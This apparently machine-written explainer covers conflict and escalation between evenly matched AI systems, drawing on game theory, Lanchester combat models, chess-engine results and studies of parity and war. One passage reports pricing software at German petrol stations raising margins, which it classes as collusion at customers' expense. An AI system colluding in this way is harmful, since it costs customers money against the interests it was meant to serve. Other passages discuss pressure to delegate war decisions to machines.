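# Escalation between two AI systems of matched strength

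## What does it mean for two AI systems to be in conflict and evenly matched?

An AI system that acts for a government or a company will sometimes face another that acts for a rival. For example, two rival navies may each use a system of about the same quality to track ships in a disputed strait and recommend responses. Each system's output then feeds into the other's input, and one side's precaution may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. Two trading firms can end up in the same position, though at much higher speed and with only money at risk. Rival trading programs have interacted for decades, but no public record shows what usually happens when two highly capable AI systems face each other in a serious confrontation between states.

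*The Age of AI* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021) brought to a wide audience the worry that leaders may not know, short of an actual conflict, "whether they are ahead or behind in an arms race". The book compares AI with nuclear weapons, for which each side could at least estimate the balance: "Warheads could be counted, and their yields were known." An AI system's abilities, by contrast, change as its developers train it, and a rival can easily copy and hide it. The book adds that even the powers that field an AI weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is", or what it will do in a given situation.

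Gardels notes in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that Cold War negotiators counted warheads and launchers and checked the count by surveillance, and that the resulting rough balance helped to deter war. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, so two rivals could be equals without knowing it, or wrongly believe that they are equals. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Schmidt called China "a peer" of the United States in AI, no longer a near-peer. Kissinger feared, at the same event, that two sides would sleepwalk through successive escalations into a crisis that neither knew how to end. These were the judgments of experienced people who had no encounters between such systems to point to.

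### Conflict and escalation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems deal with one another, defines conflict more broadly than fighting. Its definition applies to mixed-motive situations, in which the sides have opposed interests but would both lose from some outcomes. A conflict is any outcome of such a situation that could have been better for one side without being worse for the other, or in economists' terms, an outcome off the Pareto frontier. War normally counts, because both sides would have been better off with the same terms and no fighting. So do lawsuits, overfished lakes and races to the bottom on legislation.

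AI systems can be in conflict without attacking each other, as in GovSim, a test that Hammond and colleagues describe. GovSim puts language models (AI systems trained on text, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini) in charge of a shared resource such as a fishing lake or a common pasture. Of the 15 models tested, even the best sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. When the resource collapsed, all of its users did worse than they could have.

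Two AI systems can come into conflict even when each does exactly what its owner wants, if the owners' interests diverge. Aligning each system more closely with its own side, the main aim of AI safety research, does not remove the problem.

The broad definition covers both a price war and a nuclear war, so we also need a term for changes in severity. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether gradual or sudden. Using heavier weapons raises the intensity, and adding targets, places or allies widens the scope. An escalation ladder is an ordered list of actions from protest to all-out war. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known one in 1965. It has 44 rungs, from a crisis that exists mostly in words to "spasm" war, in which each side fires whatever it has.

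An escalation ladder is useful mainly for measurement. An observer who assigns each action a rung can record how far and how fast a confrontation escalated. The ladder does not predict that the sides will climb one rung at a time, or at all. The sides may also disagree about where an action belongs. Kahn wrote before there were computer networks to attack, and a government that uses software to shut down a rival's power grid may place that act several rungs lower than the rival does.

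### Zero-sum contests, equilibrium and crisis stability

Much of what people know about strong AI players comes from zero-sum games like chess and Go. Conflict in the broad sense cannot arise in these games, because any change in the outcome that helps one player hurts the other.

An equilibrium, often called a Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, as Hammond and colleagues explain, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore build a very strong player without knowing which opponent it will face. Mixed-motive games offer no such guarantee, because they often have several equilibria, and a strategy from one can do badly against a strategy from another.

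The same encounter can be zero-sum at one level and mixed-motive at the next. A duel between two fighter aircraft is close to zero-sum, but the governments that sent them would both lose if it set off a war.

A small example shows how equilibrium relates to conflict. Systems A and B simultaneously choose whether to hold back or attack. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

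| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, since a side that attacked alone would see its payoff fall from 3 to 2. So is mutual attack, since a side that stopped alone would fall from 1 to 0. Both sides would prefer mutual restraint, but once both are attacking, neither can restore it alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

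A situation has crisis stability when neither side has reason to attack first, even if it fears war. The situation in the table lacks this stability. A side that trusts the other does best to hold back, but a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If a side that held back could still retaliate effectively, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, fear alone would give it no reason to attack. Crisis stability therefore depends largely on the first-strike advantage, which is how much better it is to attack first than to be attacked first.

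A and B have identical options and identical payoffs, but this equality does not protect them. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of Cold War nuclear strategy, argued more generally in 1958 that deterrence depends less on whether the two sides are equal than on whether the balance between them is stable.

### Three meanings of "matched"

Calling two AI systems "evenly matched" may mean that their owners have put equal resources behind them, such as computing power, data, money or aircraft. It may also mean that each system wins about as often as the other, or that both sides use the same model. Researchers set up this last case on purpose in self-play, where a system plays against a copy of itself. It will also happen unintentionally when two rivals build on the same supplier's model.

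Of these, equal results bear most directly on how a contest will go. Two systems have matched strength when neither can be expected to win more than about half of its contests with the other. Matched strength describes a pair of systems in a given kind of contest, so a pair that is matched in air combat may be badly mismatched in a negotiation.

Chess players have a standard way to put a number on this, which AI researchers have borrowed. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the score that each should expect. For player A, with rating R_A, against player B, with rating R_B, the expected score is

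E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. With a gap of 0 points each player can expect 50%. The stronger player can expect 64% with a gap of 100 points and 91% with a gap of 400. After every game the player who did better than the formula predicted gains points and the other loses some, so the ratings drift towards values that fit the results.

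The formula makes "about half" precise, but it has limits that matter outside chess. It needs many games, and states do not fight many wars with the same weapons. A single number per player also cannot represent non-transitive strategies, which beat each other in a circle as in rock-paper-scissors. Finally, two players have an expected score of 50% whether they always draw or each win half their games, so the score cannot distinguish a lasting standoff between two nuclear powers from a war that either is equally likely to win.

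Two AI systems with equal resources can easily get unequal results. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024) argues that a larger AI model may not prevail over smaller ones that an opponent deploys in great numbers, despite the common assumption that the side with larger models has the advantage. It compares the smaller models to a swarm of drones that cannot sink an aircraft carrier but can neutralise it. It adds that skill in one area may have quite different causes from skill in another, and that a sudden breakthrough could reverse the order of the leaders. An estimate of relative strength based on spending or computing power could therefore be wrong or soon become out of date.

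Using the same model on both sides does not guarantee equal results either, because copies can have different information, tools, instructions and starting positions. If one copy attacks a computer network and another defends it, the attacker has an inherent but not insurmountable advantage, according to *The Age of AI*, because it chooses the target.

Two systems with a shared origin may fail to work together even when they have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. When both versions drove on the same simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. Each version followed its own rule correctly, so testing either one alone would have missed the problem.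 The experiment was small, used a model that was already old, and involved no rivalry, so its bearing on military systems is indirect, but it does count against the idea that two systems from one source will be compatible by default.

Similarity could also favour peace. A system facing a near-copy of itself might reason that its opponent will probably make the same choice, so either both will attack or both will hold back. With the payoffs in the table above, this reasoning would lead both to hold back, but decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound.

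### Where such systems meet

Research on these encounters concentrates on markets, cyber operations, air combat and crisis decisions. These are listed roughly in order of how much of the work people leave to AI as of late 2026, from most to least.

For years, trading firms have let algorithms place and cancel orders without a person approving each one. Kissinger and colleagues observed that such algorithms often earn more than human traders but occasionally make errors far larger than the worst human ones. When Hammond and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, most of these algorithms were still simple compared with the leading AI models. Rival algorithms sometimes compete too little. After German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues class this as collusion, a failure at customers'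 expense.

In cyber operations, AI agents now search for software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out much of an intrusion, while defenders use similar agents to find and repair the flaws first. People generally still choose the goals and targets, but the need for speed leads them to delegate more to the software. Schmidt warned at the Council on Foreign Relations that an active cyberwar may not leave time for a human decision.

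AI-controlled fighter aircraft are mainly still being tested. In the United States, AI software has flown a modified F-16 since late 2022, including in mock dogfights against a human-piloted fighter. Safety pilots were on board the F-16, ready to take over.

People delegate least to AI in crisis decisions. Companies such as Palantir sell armed forces planning tools that use language models, but officers decide whether to act on the tools' proposals. No government has announced that it would let an AI system choose between war and peace, and in 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to require human oversight of decisions on nuclear strategy. An AI system that only advises can still influence a crisis, particularly when a leader has minutes to choose and the system has already ranked the options. Kissinger and colleagues expected the pressure to delegate to grow. They wrote that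 once policymakers believe they need AI to understand an adversary and respond in time, delegation of critical decisions to machines "may grow inevitable".

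## Why is the outcome hard to predict when two systems are equally strong?

A government that relies on an AI system in a confrontation can easily forecast the outcome when its rival is much weaker, but forecasting is usually hard when the two are equally strong. This is partly because chance is more likely to decide the outcome, and partly because differences too small to measure can have a very large effect on it.

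### How much a small edge matters

A contest success function is a formula that converts the resources each side puts into a contest into its chance of winning. The most common one bears the name of the economist Gordon Tullock. If side A commits an amount a and side B an amount b, A wins with probability

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

According to *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), only the ratio of a to b matters, so doubling both sides' resources does not change either side's chance of winning. The exponent m describes the kind of contest and sets how strongly that ratio affects the result. The table gives A's chance of winning.

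| A's resources relative to B's | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% more | 51% | 52% | 62% |
| 20% more | 55% | 59% | 86% |
| Twice as much | 67% | 80% | 99.9% |

With equal resources, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever the value of m. The outcome is hardest to predict in this case, because picking a winner is no better than tossing a coin. The 50% result does not depend on Tullock's exact formula. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes how the economist Stergios Skaperdas derived a family of such formulas from a few general conditions. One condition, anonymity, requires that only resources distinguish the two sides. If the contest cannot end in a draw, that condition alone gives equally resourced sides a 50% chance each.

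When m is small, the outcome depends mostly on luck. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a version with m = 1 for contests such as radio jamming, where extra effort raises the chance of success but does not guarantee it in any one engagement. Luck matters little when m is large, but a forecaster then has to know which side is slightly stronger. At m = 10, an observer who misjudges the ratio of resources by 5% may mistake a 62% favourite for an even match. If one side has twice the resources, the same mistake changes the estimate of the favourite's chance only from 99.90% to 99.94%.

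Nobody has measured m for a crisis between AI systems, but chess allows a rough estimate for computing power. In the discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a contributor played two copies of Stockfish, the leading chess program, against each other, one able to search 200,000 positions and the other 100,000. The copy with the larger search won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462. If a draw counts as half a win, it scored 65%, which corresponds to an m of about 0.9. By that estimate, 5% more computing power would raise the expected score only from 50% to 51%. This was a single match of 1,000 games, and computing power may have a quite different effect in other contests.

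### How a small error can reverse the result

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled battles as a process of mutual attrition. R red units face G green units. Each red unit destroys green units at a rate r, and each green unit destroys red units at a rate g, so

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Multiplying the first equation by rR and the second by gG makes the right-hand sides identical, so rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay calls rR² and gG² the two sides' fighting strengths. The side with the greater fighting strength wins, and the constant determines how many of its units survive. This is Lanchester's square law, under which fighting strength is proportional to the effectiveness of a side's units and to the square of their number.

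*Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that if 1,000 units face 1,000 equally effective ones, both forces dwindle towards zero and neither wins. If 1,050 face 1,000, the larger force destroys the smaller one and keeps √(1,050² − 1,000²), or about 320 units. An edge of 1% would leave it about 142. A general who believes the forces are equal, but may be wrong by 5% in either direction, therefore cannot tell whether the battle will end with 320 survivors on his own side or on the enemy's. If he had 2,000 units against 1,000, the same error would matter little, because he would keep 87% of his force, and 5% more units would raise that to 88%.

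Errors in estimating effectiveness also matter. A software update that made each AI-controlled unit 10% more effective would help as much as adding 49 units per thousand.

Tactics can outweigh such differences. If two equal forces of 1,000 fight, but one arrives in two halves and the other fights each half in turn, the undivided force wins with about 707 units left. In MacKay's example, the red units are twice as numerous and the green units are three times as effective. Red wins a single battle, but if green can split red into two equal parts and fight them one after the other, green wins with nearly 60% of its force intact.

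The square law assumes that all units can fire at one another throughout the battle. When both sides fire into an area without aiming at individual targets, a linear law applies instead. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) shows that the difference between the two forces, weighted by effectiveness, then stays constant. A force of 1,050 would beat a force of 1,000 with only 50 survivors. The extreme sensitivity near equality therefore arises with aimed fire, which better matches a fight between two drone swarms.

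Lanchester's equations also leave out chance, a defect that *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) addresses. In one random version, named after the gunfight at the OK Corral, fighters fall one at a time, and the more opponents a side faces, the more likely it is to lose the next fighter. One side always reaches zero first, so equal forces no longer destroy each other completely, and chance determines which side wins.

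A standard approximation to this model gives 21 fighters a 61% chance of beating 20. With the same 5% advantage in numbers, 105 fighters have a 73% chance of beating 100, and 1,050 have a 97% chance of beating 1,000. Luck averages out over many exchanges, so a larger battle resembles a contest with a higher m. Chance therefore matters much more in a duel between two aircraft than in a battle between two large swarms.

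The square law is useful for showing how sensitive a close battle can be, but it does not reliably predict how any given one will end. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor match between Lanchester simulations and the records of particular battles to random effects of this kind.

### Predicting a result without predicting the moves

Greater skill sometimes makes a contest easier to predict. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any intersection, but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport.

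Yudkowsky later named this state of mind after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how an observer becomes less sure of a program's exact actions, and more sure of their final outcome, as the program becomes more intelligent. People who could not predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could still predict that it would steer the game towards positions it rated highly.

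Predicting that a system will get what it wants depends on its being more capable than its opponent. When two equally able systems want opposite things, the same reasoning implies that each will win, so it can't be used to predict the winner. Their moves are also hard to predict. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who builds a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help. An owner whose system outclasses every rival can still depend on the result, but an owner who faces a matched rival can't.

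The outcome is still partly predictable when the two systems want the same thing. Two skilled negotiators who both want a deal will probably reach one, even if no observer can predict its terms. This offers limited reassurance in a crisis, because fear can still lead both sides to attack.

### When each side adapts to the other

In a repeated contest, each side learns from the other, so their abilities and methods can change. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) describes how this might work between two people playing rock-paper-scissors. If one plays rock too often, the other shifts towards paper, which gives the first a reason to play more scissors. The bias moves from one choice to the next and may never settle.

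Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) modelled this chase with a generalised version of rock-paper-scissors. Both players use reinforcement learning, so each plays a move more often if that move has been doing well. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) quotes their main result, that in the zero-sum version the learning can be simple or chaotic, depending on where the players start. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to quite different behaviour, even though the rules involve no chance.

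Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether this was a peculiarity of one game. They generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each round:

Q_i(new) = (1 − α) × Q_i(old) + the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current mix of moves

The player then chooses move i with probability proportional to e^(βQ_i). α sets how fast the player forgets, and β sets how strongly it favours high-scoring moves. Galla and Farmer also varied how closely one player's gains matched the other's losses, from exactly (a zero-sum game) to not at all.

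The players' strategies tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. When the players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, the strategies usually never stopped changing, either cycling or moving chaotically. The most complex behaviour appeared when the players had long memories and their interests were mostly but not completely opposed. Galla and Farmer write that they do not know why. A crisis between two states resembles this last case more than it does chess, where the players' interests are completely opposed.

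In the most chaotic runs, a move could be almost absent for a long time, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly become common. An observer with a long record of past behaviour would have had no reason to expect the change. Payoffs also alternated between periods of small changes and bursts of large swings, much as prices do in financial markets.

A careful observer can still predict chaotic play if only a few underlying quantities drive it, by finding similar moments in the past and extrapolating from them. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found only this milder kind of chaos in games with two moves per player. Galla and Farmer argue that with many moves, no realistic amount of data would be enough to make such predictions. Adding players makes prediction harder still. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla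 and Farmer, 2016) showed that in complicated games, the range of conditions under which play settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

These results come from random games and a simple learning rule, and they apply best to systems that meet repeatedly, such as trading programs or the two sides of a long cyber campaign. A language model that advises a leader in a single crisis does not normally retrain between messages, although its answers do respond to what the other side has done. Matched strength matters because a player that could model its opponent much better would exploit it instead of chasing it. Even between equals, chaotic strategies do not always produce chaotic scores, since two rock-paper-scissors players can chase each other indefinitely and finish roughly even.

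### The counterexample of chess engines

The outcome can be predictable even when two systems are equally strong. Games between the best chess programs are among the easiest to predict when they start from an ordinary position, because nearly all of them end in a draw.

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that draws now account for about 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments, where players have days for each move and may consult engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he won with only two more wins than losses. One of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner, who won the fifth championship, had twelve more wins than losses.

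Better play probably makes the outcome harder to predict. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by self-play, play thousands of games against itself under the normal rules and nine altered sets of rules. Under all ten, draws became more common when the program had a minute for each move instead of a second. The advantage of moving first also shrank. Under normal rules, White's average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8%.

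Organisers of engine tournaments have had to work to restore some suspense. The African Chess Confederation explains that the top engines need heavily biased openings to separate them, and each engine plays the favoured side in turn. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the results of the finals Stockfish has won since 2014 in the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading event. In the 2018–19 final, 81 of the 100 games were draws. In the 2026 final, only 36 were draws, while Stockfish won 41 games and its opponent won 23.

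In 120,000 test games that Pohl ran between strong engines from biased openings, White won 49.7%, Black won 0.8% and the rest were draws. The starting position made it almost certain that Black would not win. White was about equally likely to win or draw, because the openings lie near the boundary between a won position and a drawn one. The outcome between equals is therefore harder to predict the closer the contest starts to such a boundary.

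A long series between equals is much easier to predict than a single game. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1312* (2025) records a test of two almost identical versions of Stockfish over 212,934 games. The newer version won 54,643, lost 54,618 and drew the rest, for a score of 50.01%. Either version could have won any one of those games. That uncertainty matters more to a government in a nuclear crisis, which cares about one outcome, than to a trading firm, which may care mostly about its total over many trades.

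### What makes a contest between equals predictable?

In chess, neither side can win from many positions against good play, and a small edge or mistake usually leaves the game in one of them. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) similarly assumes, in a general model of contests, that a tie becomes more likely as the contest gets closer. Some cyber contests can also reach a stable standoff. Where a standoff is possible, matched strength may be a reason to expect one. A Lanchester battle to the finish allows no standoff, so a tiny difference is enough to decide it.

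Chess players can also see the whole board. Hidden information makes the outcome uncertain again, even when both sides' total strength is public. In the game Colonel Blotto, two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Suppose each has 100 troops for three battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. A commander who sends 34, 33 and 33 loses two of the three to a rival who sends 0, 50 and 50. Any fixed plan loses to a rival who guesses it, so a sensible commander chooses partly at random.

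Predictability also depends on how much damage one early blow can do. A chess player who moves first gains very little, and the opponent has the whole game to recover. In a Lanchester battle between two forces of 1,000, a side that destroyed 10% of the enemy before the enemy could reply would win with about 436 survivors. When an early blow does that much damage, the result depends on who acts first, and a few seconds or a false alarm may decide that.

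A forecast can also be right about one aspect of the contest, such as who wins, how much each side loses or how events unfold, and wrong about another.

| Contest between equals | Winner | Cost | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess from a balanced position | Nearly always a draw | Negligible | Very hard to predict |
| Random version of a Lanchester battle, fought to the finish | A coin toss | Very high for both sides | Attrition, with random swings |
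| Repeated rock-paper-scissors between learning players | Roughly even over time | Usually small | Can be chaotic |

The winner's losses in the battle are much easier to predict than which side will win. When two sides of 1,000 fighters meet in the OK Corral model, the winner typically has about 190 left. A government that could not say which side would win could still be fairly sure that it would lose about four-fifths of its force if it won.

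In chess, an observer can predict the result but not the sequence of moves. Tomašev and colleagues estimated that AlphaZero treats about 2.6 trillion sequences as plausible for the first ten moves by each side. Even an observer with a copy of the program could not foresee every game. When the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,000 games from a single opening, always choosing its top-rated move, the results still varied because small timing differences between its parallel searches changed the moves.

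Escalation depends on what happens during a confrontation as well as how it ends. Two governments could correctly expect their systems to reach a standoff and still fail to foresee an exchange along the way that sinks a ship or draws in an ally.

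## Are equals more likely to fight, and do they fight longer?

When neither side knows who would win, both may become cautious, or each may expect to win. Political scientists have debated for decades which effect is stronger, using the record of wars between states. Biologists have studied a similar question in animals, paying more attention to how long fights last.

### The bargaining model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two rational governments would fight when they could avoid the damage and expense of war by agreeing in advance on a division that reflects their chances of winning. In his model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory.

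1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p.
2. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.
3. A settlement gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers it to war if x is greater than p − c_A, and B prefers it if x is less than p + c_B.
4. Any x between those two limits is better than war for both. This bargaining range has a width of c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

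With even odds and losses from fighting of 0.1 each, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. If A had an 80% chance of winning, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. That range is just as wide, so equality alone does not make a deal harder to find.

The model assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon considers both assumptions mild. Two princes cannot share a throne, for example, but the loser's backers can usually accept money or concessions on another issue.

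Now suppose that each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each values war at 0.6 and refuses to accept less, and because the two demands add up to 1.2, no deal can satisfy both. This is mutual optimism. If A puts its own chance at p and B puts its own chance at r, a deal exists only when

p + r − 1 ≤ c_A + c_B

The left side is the amount by which the two estimates together exceed 100%. The right side is the total cost of fighting, so when war would cost more, the two sides can be more optimistic and still reach a deal. If a nuclear war would cost each side more than half the value of the prize, two governments could reach a deal even if both were certain of victory. If fighting cost each side only 2% of the prize's value, as it might in a contest between uncrewed machines or in a cyberattack, estimates of 53% on both sides would be enough to rule out a deal.

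### Why rivals do not correct each other's estimates

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon accepts that such disagreements matter but asks how they could last between rational governments. Two rational observers with the same information should reach the same estimate. A lasting disagreement therefore requires private information, meaning facts that only one side has, such as the quality of its troops or its plan of attack. Even then, each side should realise that its estimate leaves out the other's secrets, and both could gain by pooling what they know.

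Rivals often do not reveal their true strength, because each also wants a better deal. A weak state gains by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may need to hide its strength to keep an attack effective. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not have just announced this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

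Rivals also disbelieve a state's warnings that it is willing to fight. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A signal is more convincing if a bluffing state would not dare to send it. Mobilising troops is such a signal, partly because it creates a real risk of war.

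Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, objects that soldiers and leaders have often found easy ways to prove what they have. For example, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations in 1887. But states may not want to use such methods. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that begin with no secrets and then choose how much to arm. Each gains by keeping the other unsure how much it has armed, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

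Governments can also fight when they agree completely about their relative strength. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and A's cost of war is 0.1, but A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight. If each side is equally likely to win, A could demand half the prize and be sure of peace, but it does better on average by demanding 0.55. B will resist that demand only if its cost is below 0.05, so the chance of war is 25%. If A had an 80% chance of winning, its best demand would rise to 0.85, but B would also be willing to concede more, so the chance of war would still be 25%.

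### Why equality could still matter

So far the model gives no reason to expect more wars between equals, but the way private information affects the odds does. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argues that the gap between what the two sides know is greatest near parity, and that this makes conflict more likely.

Two sides that look exactly equal may fail to reach a deal if each has secretly improved its system by 5% and assumes that its rival has not. Under the contest formula with m = 10, in which small advantages count heavily, both put their chance of winning at 62%. With costs of 0.1 each, they demand 0.52 apiece and cannot agree. If one side visibly had twice the other's resources, the same secret improvements would make their estimates add up to only 100.1%, rather than 124%, and a deal would be easy to find. The effect would be smaller with a lower m, or if each government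 allowed for its rival's secrets as well as its own.

A government's confidence in its estimate also matters. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent's forces favours peace when the available information justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often overstate how precise their estimates are, which can make war more likely. He expects this to happen most often when the officials who run diplomacy are not involved in making the estimate, or when leaders have no combat experience. An AI system that reported a 62% chance of victory without a margin of error could encourage the same mistake.

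### Balance or preponderance?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether equality keeps the peace. Kenneth Waltz and other realists held that, because no world government can restrain states, states protect themselves by balancing against whoever is strongest. On this view, little stops a dominant state from imposing its will, while a state that faces an equal has reason to be careful. A.F.K. Organski argued the reverse in 1958 with his theory of power transition, in which the danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger approaches the strength of the leading state. Blainey also thought peace more likely when one side is clearly stronger, because both sides can then see who would win.

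Statistical studies of states slightly favour the view that equals are more likely to fight. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was generally more likely between states of about equal power when each factor was examined separately. But when the factors were considered together, the lack of an overwhelming power advantage ranked only fifth among six conditions that made a pair prone to war, behind, in order, being neighbours, having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy and lacking democracy. Reed's later analysis also found more militarised conflict between states of nearly equal power.

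The link between parity and conflict may partly reflect the conditions in which states formed. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, points out that states tend to come into existence in regional clusters, so neighbours often start out with similar strength, and that their relative strength then changes little. When he accounted for the conditions under which states entered the international system, the link between parity and militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no link between parity and full-scale wars.

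Escaping parity does not necessarily make a state safer. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, found that unequal pairs of states seemed less prone to conflict, but that large and powerful states fought more in general. A gain in power by one state therefore raised the risk of conflict, even if it made the pair less equal.

The results also depend on how a researcher frames the question. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an open textbook, analyses confrontations from 1816 to 2014 in two ways. The first analysis compares the two states within a pair and finds that the stronger one is more likely to start a confrontation. The second compares pairs with each other and finds fewer confrontations among unequal pairs. The chapter presents these findings as support for opposite theories, but only the second analysis directly compares equal pairs with unequal ones. In both, the effect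 of relative power is negligible in practice. In the first, doubling a state's relative power raises the odds that it starts a confrontation by about 6%, while being neighbours multiplies them by about 23.

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, measured uncertainty about the outcome of a war instead of equality between two states. Their measure includes third parties that might join in, because a war is harder to forecast when several strong outsiders could change the outcome. They found that uncertainty makes states more cautious. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that the probability of conflict fell from 15.6% to 9.7% as uncertainty rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th. In a separate model of yearly totals, the expected number of conflicts fell from about 11 to less than 1. The size of the effect depends on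 the model, but its direction supports the realists.

Caution and mutual optimism can coexist, because equal strength makes the outcome uncertain but does not guarantee that leaders recognise the uncertainty. A government that knows it cannot predict the outcome may hold back, while one that wrongly thinks it can predict the outcome may attack.

*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports no consensus on whether disputes are more likely when power is equal or when one side is dominant. In *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, Beck, King and Zeng suggest this may be because the causes of conflict have tiny effects on most pairs of states, which have almost no chance of fighting, but large and stable effects on pairs that are already close to fighting. If so, an average over all pairs would understate the importance of equality between two armed rivals in a crisis. Any single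 case would still be hard to predict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that if private information causes war, explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

These data provide little direct evidence about AI. The usual index of national power combines military spending, troops, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population, none of which measures the quality of a state's AI systems.

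### The war of attrition

Equality has a clearer effect on how long a fight lasts than on whether it starts. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the simplest model, the war of attrition, in 1974. Two sides compete for a prize, and each takes steady losses until one gives up. The other then takes the prize, and neither recovers its losses.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side spends 1 per day. A side is indifferent between staying and quitting when its rival has a 1% chance of quitting each day, because a 1% chance of winning 100 offsets the 1 it spends. In general, that chance is the daily spending divided by the value of the prize. In the symmetric equilibrium both sides quit at this rate, so the contest has about a 2% chance of ending each day and lasts 50 days on average. Each side spends an average of 50, so together they spend 100, the full value of the prize. Each has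 a half chance of winning, so its average net gain is zero.

About 14% of contests last more than 100 days, by which time even the winner has spent more than the prize is worth. Continuing is still rational at every point, because the money already spent can't be recovered and both sides face the same gamble each day as they did on the first.

If both sides know which of them will run out of money first, the contest can end almost at once, because the poorer side gains nothing by waiting and should quit on the first day. Two equals can also avoid a wasteful contest if they share a convention about who gives way, such as letting whoever already holds the territory keep it. Following the convention is also an equilibrium, but both sides need to agree on which difference decides who gives way.

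### Fighting to find out who is stronger

*Evolution of fighting behaviour* (Enquist and Leimar, 1983) introduced the sequential assessment model, in which the two sides learn about their relative strength while they fight, unlike in the war of attrition. Two animals begin a contest unsure which is the better fighter. Each exchange, such as a push or a bite, gives both a noisy indication of the difference in their fighting ability. An animal averages these indications and gives up when its estimate of its own relative ability falls below a threshold. The threshold is low at first, when the estimate is unreliable, and rises as evidence accumulates.

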